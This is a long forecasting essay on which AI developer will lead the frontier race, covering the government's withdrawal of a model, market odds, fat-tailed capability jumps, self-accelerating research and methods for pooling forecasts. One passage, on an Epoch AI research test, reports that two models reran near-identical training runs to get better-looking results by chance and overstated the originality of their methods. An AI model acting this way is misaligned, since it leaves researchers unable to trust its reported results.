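The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, describing it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the government stopped the top model over something much weaker models could do, and forecasters can't predict such orders just by watching which models become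 dangerous.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

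The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

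It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export law covers the "release" of technology, but that a person using Fable 5 sees only the model's answers. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

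In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but harmless requests are blocked more often than before.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same weeks. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its own arrangement as voluntary too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction on OpenAI as a sign that the government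 was not just singling out Anthropic.

The ECI includes models that are no longer available, so Anthropic's 86-day lead that summer includes the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. Counting only publicly available models would give those days to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro was next in the September scores. OpenAI would then have led for 48% of the time between 9 June and 5 December, up from 37%.

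### How the betting moved

The withdrawal did not lower Anthropic's price in the Polymarket contract about which company would have the best model at the end of June. Traders gave Anthropic an 85% chance on 11 June, the day before the order, and 91% two days after the order, according to Struct, a site that tracks the exchange.

| Date in June | Anthropic has the best model on 30 June | Fable 5 is back by 1 July |
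|---|---|---|
| 11 | 85% | – |
| 14 | 91% | – |
| 16 | 93% | 78% |
| 23 | 98% | 17% |

By 23 June, traders thought Fable 5 would probably not be back by the end of the month, but they were almost certain that Anthropic would win anyway. The contract depends on the Arena rankings, where Anthropic already led with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 13 June, Struct showed traders giving one version of that model about an 83% chance of being first. Anthropic's price probably rose mainly because rivals were running out of time to overtake it.

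Anthropic's year-end odds also held up. A few days after the order, Kalshi gave it a 62.4% chance of having the best model at the end of 2026, slightly above the 59% in mid-May.

Traders were much less sure when Fable 5 would return. On 15 June they put the chance of a return by 22 June at 59.5%, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). A day later, Struct showed only 34%. Struct also showed that small trades on 23 June implied about a 55% chance of a return by 31 July. Traders therefore thought the model could easily stay off for another five weeks, but it came back on 1 July.

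Fable 5 came back on 1 July, which met Polymarket's deadline of midnight that day. Kalshi described its contract, then at 57%, as covering a return "before July 1", and by that wording Fable 5 missed the deadline by a day.

### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic had survived a different kind of government pressure earlier in the year. On 27 February, after Anthropic pushed for limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's predicted value at its IPO fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion on one trading site, then recovered within a day or two, while Polymarket's chance of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

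Traders had two good reasons to stay calm. They gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court, and most lawyers who commented thought it covered only work done under Pentagon contracts. Astral Codex Ten estimated that Anthropic might lose about 10% of its business if the designation stood. The expected loss was therefore 0.28 × 10%, or about 3% of a $550 billion value (roughly $15 billion), and the first fall in the forecast was five times as large.

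Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a far more severe ban, on any commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least two of these work for the military. Without them, Anthropic could not have remained a frontier developer. All three also own large stakes in Anthropic, so they had a strong reason to lobby for the narrower reading. By June, Kalshi was describing Anthropic as a nearly trillion-dollar company.

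### Developers that slow themselves down

A leader can also stop voluntarily. In a September essay, Dario Amodei asked for shared safety rules, an international agreement on how fast AI should advance, and outside evaluators who can see what a developer's own staff see. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators, but the release schedule hardly changed. IBTimes Australia noted that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

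In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period meant to limit the speed of AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then also called for a slower pace but did not commit to specific measures.

At the recent rate of progress, one 14-day wait sets a developer back about half a point on the ECI, a tenth of the margin by which Fable 5.2 took the lead. The effect could grow if the wait applies to every round of improvement, because 14 days adds 16% to a 90-day round but doubles one that AI has shortened to 14 days. A rival without the rule could then catch up quickly, so a forecaster who expects self-improvement to decide the race needs to know whether OpenAI and Google adopt similar limits.

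### Estimating a rate from one event

Dividing the number of forced withdrawals of a leading model by the years elapsed gives an unreliable annual rate. There has been one withdrawal in the roughly 3.7 years between GPT-4's release and December 2026, which gives 1/3.7, or 0.27 a year. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal, the same method would have given a rate of zero, implying that a withdrawal was impossible.

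Statisticians avoid this with a weak prior, an assumption about the rate that a small amount of data can outweigh. A common choice, the Jeffreys prior, amounts to adding half an imaginary event to the record. If withdrawals happen at random and at a constant but unknown rate, and a forecaster has seen n of them in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + ½)

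With one event in 3.7 years, the chance of another in the next year is 1 − (3.7/4.7)^1.5, or 30%. On 11 June, with no events in 3.25 years, the chance of a first event in the next year would have been about 13%.

Laplace's rule, which adds a whole imaginary event instead of half of one, would raise the estimate from 30% to 38%. Treating 0.27 a year as the exact rate would lower it to 24%. The data are consistent with a much wider range. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 90% interval for the rate runs from about one withdrawal every 21 years to slightly more than one a year, which corresponds to a 5% to 65% chance of a withdrawal in the next year.

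Polymarket traders put the risk of another withdrawal above the formula's estimate. In early July they gave a 44% chance that the government would remove another major model by the end of 2026 (Orrery, *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?*), while the formula would have given about 19%. They gave 31% for another Anthropic model (Orrery, *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*), which suggests that they saw Anthropic as the most likely target. That matters to anyone forecasting whether Anthropic will stay ahead. However, both contracts had little trading, and by early December there had been no second withdrawal.

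### One day or the whole race

Under the Jeffreys prior, the average rate is 1.5/3.7, or about 0.41 withdrawals a year. If each lasts 19 days, some leading model is missing about 2% of the time (0.41 × 19/365). This overstates the risk to a contract on Anthropic at the end of December, because the order might apply to another company and because Anthropic's older models might win without the missing one.

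Any forced withdrawal before AGI could change which developer gets there first. Metaculus's latest median date for AGI is November 2030, and by the same formula there is about a two in three chance of at least one more forced withdrawal by then. A developer stopped in 2028 doesn't get the lost time back when the order ends. Suppose the leader needs 40 more days to build AGI and its closest rival needs 50. If a government stops the leader's work for 19 days, the rival finishes first by nine days. The same stop might not affect how a contract settles a month after the order ends.

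A stop of 19 days can change the winner only if the leader would otherwise have won by less than that, and most of the past technology races had larger gaps. The stop also has to interrupt research, not just sales. The June order partly did this, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Suppose AI doubles researchers' speed and an order takes it away from half of them. Their average speed falls from 2 to 1.5 times what it would be without AI, so the developer loses about five days of progress over the 19 days. If AI did nearly all the research, a developer ordered to stop running it could lose almost the full 19 days.

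Most of the harm to a leader would come from longer stops. If nine in ten stops lasted 19 days and one in ten lasted a year, the average would be 54 days, and the chance of a stop covering a given date would rise from 2% to 6%. A year is also longer than any current lead. Even Chinese developers would benefit from a stop that long if it applied to all the American companies. In July, US government evaluators judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

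### Whether the old rate still applies

The formula assumes that a withdrawal was as likely in 2023 as it is now, which is hard to believe. The estimate also depends heavily on the period chosen and on what counts as an event.

| Record up to December 2026 | Events | Chance of another within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since GPT-4 | 1 | 30% |
| Since January 2025, when the Trump administration took office | 1 | 47% |
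| Since January 2026 | 1 | 67% |
| Since GPT-4, also counting GPT-5.6's limited release | 2 | 45% |

The 67% figure is the least trustworthy, because a forecaster who starts the record shortly before the only event is bound to get a high rate. The 47% figure is easier to defend, because its record starts at a change of administration, which can be justified as a starting point without referring to the event.

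Commerce officials have shown no regret about the order. According to S&P Global, the head of the department's export-control bureau said the decision rested on its own evaluation of the risks. The department could send a similar letter quickly, and Congress has not set rules for when the government may use one.

Yet withdrawals could become rarer as the government gets involved earlier. It reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*) and was still keeping the text secret in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If officials test a model before its launch, they can object then, and the developer will delay the model instead of withdrawing it. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.6.

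A reasonable estimate is therefore a 30% to 45% chance of another forced withdrawal within a year, and a government-requested delay is probably more likely. For a monthly contract, a delay may matter more than a withdrawal. Anthropic's older models were in first place on Arena while Fable 5 was unavailable, but a challenger that needs its new model to take the lead can't win until the public can use that model.

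## Fat tails: new methods and self-accelerating research

Sudden advances in research, like government orders, are rare events that could decide the race. A developer that is far behind could find a much better method and jump into first place, or the leader could use its AI to speed up its research so much that nobody else can catch up. Forecasters who use a bell curve will underestimate both possibilities, because it assigns almost no probability to very large surprises. A fat-tailed distribution assigns them a much higher probability.

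### An outsider ten points behind

In the September 2026 ECI scores, the best model from China's Z.ai was about ten points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or nearly nine months at the recent pace of progress. Suppose an outsider this far behind and the leader each release one more model, and a forecaster expects both to improve equally. The forecaster still expects a ten-point gap, but either model could turn out better or worse than expected.

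If each model's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points, half of all models score within 2.7 points of their expected score. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The outsider needs a swing of ten points, or 1.77 standard deviations, which has about a 4% chance of happening.

A Cauchy distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far fatter tails. With a scale of 2.7 points, it also puts half of all models within 2.7 points of their expected score. When we subtract one Cauchy variable from another, their scales add, so the difference has a scale of 5.4 points. The outsider's chance of overtaking is

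1/2 − arctan(10 / 5.4) / π

or about 16%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the gap and on the size of a typical surprise, yet one could give the outsider four times the chance that the other does.

In about half of the upsets under the Cauchy distribution, the outsider wins mainly because the leader's new model does badly. But a leader can keep offering its old model. If the old model scores three points below the new one's expected score, the leader can't do worse than that, and the outsider's chance falls to about 8% with Cauchy distributions and 1.5% with bell curves.

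### What the reasoning models show about the tail

The clearest real jumps came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. On the ECI, o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than the previous best model, and the full version of o1 added another 6.0 points in December. From GPT-4's release to June 2026, 17 later models set a new record, and o1-mini and the full o1 account for 35% of the total gain. The median gain was 2.0 points, and none of the other 15 models added more than 3.2.

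The table shows how many of the 17 gains we would expect to be large under three distributions with that median. In the exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a given gain halves with every extra two points, so its tail is fatter than a bell curve's but much thinner than a Cauchy distribution's.

| Distribution of gains | Over 6 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (positive half) | 0.7 | 0.01 |
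| Exponential | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Cauchy (positive half) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Actual record | 2 | 0 |

The exponential distribution fits best. Using its two-sided version for both models in the outsider example gives a 9% chance of an upset, or 4% if the leader can fall back on its old model. But the record is too short to rule out the other distributions. Even the bell curve gives a 14% chance of at least two gains over six points, and the Cauchy distribution gives an 11% chance of no gains over ten points. Both large gains also came from the same new method, so they may be a single surprise.

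DeepSeek-R1 is a better test of what an outsider can do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model, on 26 December 2024. V3 scored 9.6 points below o1, almost the same gap as in the example. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model and released it 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, which left it three points behind o1. By late May 2025, an updated R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o3.

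R1 therefore shows that an outsider can close most of a ten-point gap very quickly, but DeepSeek used a kind of training that OpenAI had already shown to work. If DeepSeek had released R1 before OpenAI's first reasoning models, R1 would have led the best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by almost ten points.

Reasoning models also sped up progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models. Extending the older trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Most of that 28-point error built up in the two years after the first jump. Forecasters should therefore allow for surprises in the rate of progress as well as in individual models. The faster rate may not apply to every ability, because Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers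 can check answers and developers can easily train on them.

Some jumps are missing from the public record. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found more than eight months' worth of progress between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. Eight months of progress at the usual pace is about nine ECI points. That is a larger gain than either o1-mini's or R1's, although this one is measured from Anthropic's own earlier model, not from the best model available.

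### The size of an upset

A yes-or-no forecast gives the probability of an event but not the size of its consequences. Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock made this point in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A winning contract on which company has the top model pays one dollar whether that model leads by one point or by 30. A one-point lead might barely affect a rival company or a government, but a 30-point lead might hurt them badly.

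In the example of the outsider ten points behind, the distribution affects the size of the lead even more than it affects the chance of an upset. These figures use the simplest version, in which the leader can't fall back on its old model.

| Outsider finishes ahead by more than | Bell curve | Exponential | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| 5 points | 0.4% | 3% | 11% |
| 10 points | 0.02% | 1% | 8% |
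| 20 points | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 6% |

If the outsider overtakes, its median lead is 1.7 points with bell curves and 11 points with Cauchy distributions. The average Cauchy lead is infinite, because very large leads don't become rare quickly enough. Anyone using the Cauchy distribution to calculate an expected loss would have to set an upper limit, and the answer would depend mostly on that limit.

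Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers later argued in *False Dichotomy Alert* that people can improve their probability estimates and prepare for extreme events at the same time. One way is to ask several yes-or-no questions with different thresholds, like the rows of the table. Together, the answers estimate how likely upsets of different sizes are.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb and several colleagues replied that forecasting tournaments are a poor way to assess tail risk. That is a serious problem here, because it would take dozens of comparable races to tell whether the chance of a ten-point upset is 1% or 8%. But some decisions don't need such precision. If a government can spend $1 million to prevent a $200 million loss, the precaution is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%, which includes both 1% and 8%.

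### How a small lead can grow

Self-accelerating research is a tail scenario that favours the leader, because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. The size of that lead would depend on how strongly a developer's current capability affects its rate of improvement.

Let x be a developer's capability, and suppose two developers follow the same path, with one two months behind. If capability grows in proportion to itself,

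dx/dt = x

growth is exponential and the ratio between the two stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 12% ahead.

Growth is much more extreme if it depends on the square of capability:

dx/dt = x²

With time in months, the quantity 1/x then falls by exactly one each month. When it reaches zero, x is infinite. Mathematicians call this a blow-up. No real system can get there, so the equation has to stop applying at some point, but it can still describe the period before that. Since 1/x equals the months left until the blow-up, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

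(time left + 2) / (time left)

where the time left is the leader's.

| Months left to the leader's blow-up | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3 |

The follower is two months behind in every row, but the leader can do more in two months as its doublings get faster. With 12 months left, the leader's next doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. *AI 2027* relies on a similar effect when its Chinese developer's lag shrinks in calendar time but grows in research progress.

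The ratio also shows how much the follower must improve to win. With 12 months left, the follower would reach its blow-up first if it suddenly became 1.17 times as good as the leader at turning a given level of capability into progress. With one month left, it would have to become three times as good. A new method like R1's could therefore change the winner early on but would probably come too late near the end.

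### What could stop a lead from growing

One limit is computing power. Even very fast researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even so, this could be compatible with METR's own estimate of a doubling. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, overall speed becomes

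1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) = 2.0

Making the first 55% infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2 times. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to speed up the remaining 45% too.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to value computing power highly. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. If research output were proportional to compute, this would imply that agents raise output by 1/0.7 − 1, or about 43%. With diminishing returns to compute, the implied benefit would be smaller. Asked separately about staff, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team, which implies a benefit of up to 67% by the same reasoning.

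Copying also limits the leader's advantage. R1 appeared 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning models. If a follower could always copy whatever the leader had one month ago, the leader's advantage with one month left would be 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Copying is harder when the leader keeps its best models private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, which rivals can't rent as they can Fable 5.2.

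Leaks could help rivals even more. A rival that stole the leader's best model would immediately have the same capability, although it might lack the chips to improve the model as quickly. Ideas can also leak. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, but his argument makes sense only if rivals could use the information.

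Finally, research may get harder as easy ideas run out. If capability grew in proportion to its own square root, the leader's relative advantage would shrink over time. If two developers started from zero, two months apart, the leader would have 1.44 times its rival's capability one year after the leader started, but only 1.09 times after four years.

In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version, an initial gain in research speed leads to a second gain 10% to 20% as large, and each later gain shrinks by the same factor. Together, the later gains add only 11% to 25% to the first. A loop like this would speed up research and help whoever had it, but progress would not keep accelerating on its own. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated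 AI and that he could be wrong too.

### Is research already accelerating itself?

The best evidence for acceleration is METR's November report on Anthropic. On the company's own version of the ECI, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the speedup is much less clear in the scores of public models alone.

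In the squared equation, the growth rate doubles each time the time left before the blow-up halves. If Anthropic's growth rate rose gradually by the factor of 1.9 over the 12 months to October 2026, the blow-up would come about 13 months later, in November 2027. Even if the equation is right, the date is very uncertain, because the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, would put the blow-up 40 months and six months after October 2026, respectively.

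Self-acceleration may well be the wrong explanation, because in Rodriguez's description, the line on Anthropic's chart suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. Gradual self-acceleration would make the line steeper every month, whereas a single improvement in methods could produce one bend followed by a straight line, and reasoning models produced a similar bend in the ECI. METR's 80% attribution to AI favours self-acceleration, but METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers only tasks whose results are easy to check.

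Other evidence on speed is mixed. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good as before, though some of his METR colleagues disagree. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, but the comparison with Anthropic is rough because Anthropic's data include unreleased models and start from a different baseline.

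METR's other November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), compared public AI models with people on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. The length of task that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes, had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart had shown a doubling time of about four months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that other ways of analysing the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the difference between four months and 3.6 is too small to be good evidence of acceleration. The first equation, in which a lead does not compound, also predicts a constant doubling time.

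### Can AI do the rest of the research?

Self-acceleration needs AI that can choose and interpret experiments as well as write code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Twenty models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them, so differences in coding ability could not affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts in total and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

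Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

Their final scores show no such acceleration, with performance by that measure doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be right if experts improve slowly late in a run, because a slightly better final score would then correspond to a large saving in compute. The efficiency figure is relevant to how much a developer can do with its chips, but the final scores give forecasters a reason not to treat the three-month doubling as a general measure of research progress.

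TasteVal also gave the models a problem to work on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, designed by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a new training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

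Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, or 15% after adjusting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and both overstated the originality of methods based on existing work. A researcher would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which reduces the time the models save.

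Two newer models did better, but they had an unfair advantage because they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. This was only one research problem, though, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly.

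Other tests of judgement gave similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI models chose the better of two safety research proposals. Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

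OpenAI's figures show the same unevenness in everyday work. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. In one breakdown by task type, they succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Staff said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

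These results are consistent with AI making human researchers much faster but not yet being able to replace them. That could be enough to double Anthropic's pace and keep a small lead from shrinking. For the squared equation to hold, AI would also have to speed up the steps that still slow research down, including choosing what to work on. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

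A large lead in capability might still not decide who benefits most. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that takes two years to approve and adopt a new system gains little at first from a model that is two months ahead. The researchers take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones.

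Their argument matters least for forecasting who will first pass a test of AGI, because a developer can do that inside its laboratory. It matters much more for forecasting which company will be the largest. If customers adopt AI slowly, a rival with a slightly worse model but better distribution has time to catch up, or to win without the best model. This would not apply if the leader's AI could do the leader's research and run new businesses without waiting for existing organisations to change.

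## Comparing the forecasts and combining them into one

The forecasts so far have three different favourites. Most of them answer different questions, though, so few of them contradict each other.

| Question | Date | Evidence | Forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leader at one milestone reach the next one first? | Races from 1945 to 1975 | Superpower races | Yes, 43–67% | Only four races |
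| Who leads the ECI in the long run? | December 2026 | Past changes of leader | OpenAI 77% | Assumes constant rates |
| Who is first on Arena on 31 December 2026? | August 2026 | Kalshi prices | Anthropic 66%, OpenAI 14.5%, xAI 9% | Depends on voters' taste |
| Who is first on Arena on 30 November 2026? | 24 November 2026 | Polymarket prices | Google 97%, Anthropic 1.5% | Looks only six days ahead |
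| Who has the best AI at the end of 2026? | Early 2026 | FutureSearch's ranking of resources | Anthropic, with no probability | Unstated weights |
| Who builds AGI first? | June 2026 | 78 Metaculus users | Google 33%, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 22%, others 19% | Nobody can score it until AGI arrives |
| Who reveals human-level AGI first? | November 2025 | Manifold prices | OpenAI 29%, Google 24%, Anthropic 12% | Play money, and possibly a judgement call in 2030 |
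| Who builds AGI first, going by chips alone? | December 2025 | Estimates of chips in use | OpenAI 28%, Google 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, xAI 10% | Ignores existing leads |
| How might the race unfold? | April 2025 | Trends and tabletop exercises | A fictional company wins | The exact story is very unlikely |

The last row is *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast" in an interview with Lawfare, but it doesn't give any real developer a probability of winning, so it can't be averaged with the other forecasts.

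### Which forecasts really disagree

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers on its index on 4 September 2026, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the two leaders. Less than six weeks later, traders gave Google a 70% chance of being first on Arena at the end of October, and Google did finish first. The ranking and the traders' forecast could both be right, because Arena measures something different from the index and Google launched a new flagship before the contract settled.

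In late 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, The Information reported. Announcing AGI is a separate event from building it, so these odds don't conflict with the forecasts of who will build it first.

In August, Kalshi traders and the expert panel disagreed about the year-end LiveBench coding contract, with the traders putting Anthropic's chance at nearly 60% and the panel at 35%. 商傳媒 reported that OpenAI had four of the top six models, and that seven of the eight panellists thought a version of GPT-5.6 built for coding, which OpenAI had not released, was most likely to change the result. The traders apparently gave more weight to Anthropic's existing lead, while the panel gave more to possible new releases.

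The Metaculus forecast also differs from the chip-based model's on who will build AGI first. Metaculus users gave Anthropic 26%, seven points more than its share of chips would justify. They presumably thought Anthropic used its chips better than its rivals did.

### Three ways to combine two forecasts

The simplest method is the plain average. For Anthropic's chance on LiveBench, 60% and 35% average to 47.5%.

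Another method averages the log-odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% becomes 1.5 and 35% becomes 0.54. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives 0.90, or a probability of 47.3%. The two methods nearly always agree this closely when the probabilities are moderate, but they differ more for long shots. If two forecasters give an outsider 1% and 10%, the plain average is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%.

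A third method multiplies the odds without taking the root. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each method is correct and checked the results by simulation. The plain average is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and each forecast gives the probability for one case. Multiplying is correct when two forecasters start from even odds and then see separate evidence. Averaging log-odds is correct if both forecasters also overreact, reporting log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the plain average gives 55%, the log-odds average 57% and multiplication 63%.

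The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average with an example that suits a three-way race. Three experts each give a different developer 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each developer 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Rescaling raises each to 33.3%, but then the combined forecast for a developer depends on whether anyone also asked about its rivals. In reply, a commenter simulated experts who watched the same evidence build up but stopped watching at different times. Averaging log-odds did better than the plain average in that simulation, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more evidence.

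*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging log-odds also works better on real forecasts, although the plain average often beats more complicated methods. The difference was small on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, where the log-odds average had a Brier score of 0.116 and the plain average 0.122, calculated only on the probability of "yes". Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores about twice as much as switching methods did.

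### Pushing the average outwards

If two forecasters both say 60%, either average is 60%, even if their reasons are completely different. Satopää and Ungar (2015) showed in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average does not pool the forecasters' separate information. A 60% forecast is odds of 1.5, so if both forecasters started from 50% and their evidence was independent, the right combined odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%.

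Extremizing moves the average part of the way there by multiplying the log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 1.5 turns 60% into 65%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proved, for a similar kind of average, that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different information. But on the same Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened another common score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

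In a three-way race, the push should move the average forecast away from one third, not from 50%. Suppose two forecasters start by giving Anthropic a one-third chance, or odds of 1 to 2, and separate evidence leads each of them to 50%, or 1 to 1. Each forecaster's evidence doubles the odds, so the combined evidence should quadruple them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Pushing the average away from 50% would leave it unchanged, because it is already 50%.

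The table pools two full forecasts from November 2025, one from Metaculus and one from Manifold. Their rules differ, so the example only shows the method. The table leaves out all other developers and rescales the remaining three to 100%. With three contenders, forecasters usually average the log-odds by multiplying the two forecasts for each contender, taking the square root and rescaling. For Google, √(0.473 × 0.369) is 0.418. The three results add up to 0.987, so Google gets 0.418/0.987, or 42.4%. The last row raises each of these results to the power of 1.5 and rescales again.

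| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 47.3% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Manifold | 36.9% | 44.6% | 18.5% |
| Plain average | 42.1% | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| Log-odds average | 42.4% | 36.4% | 21.2% |
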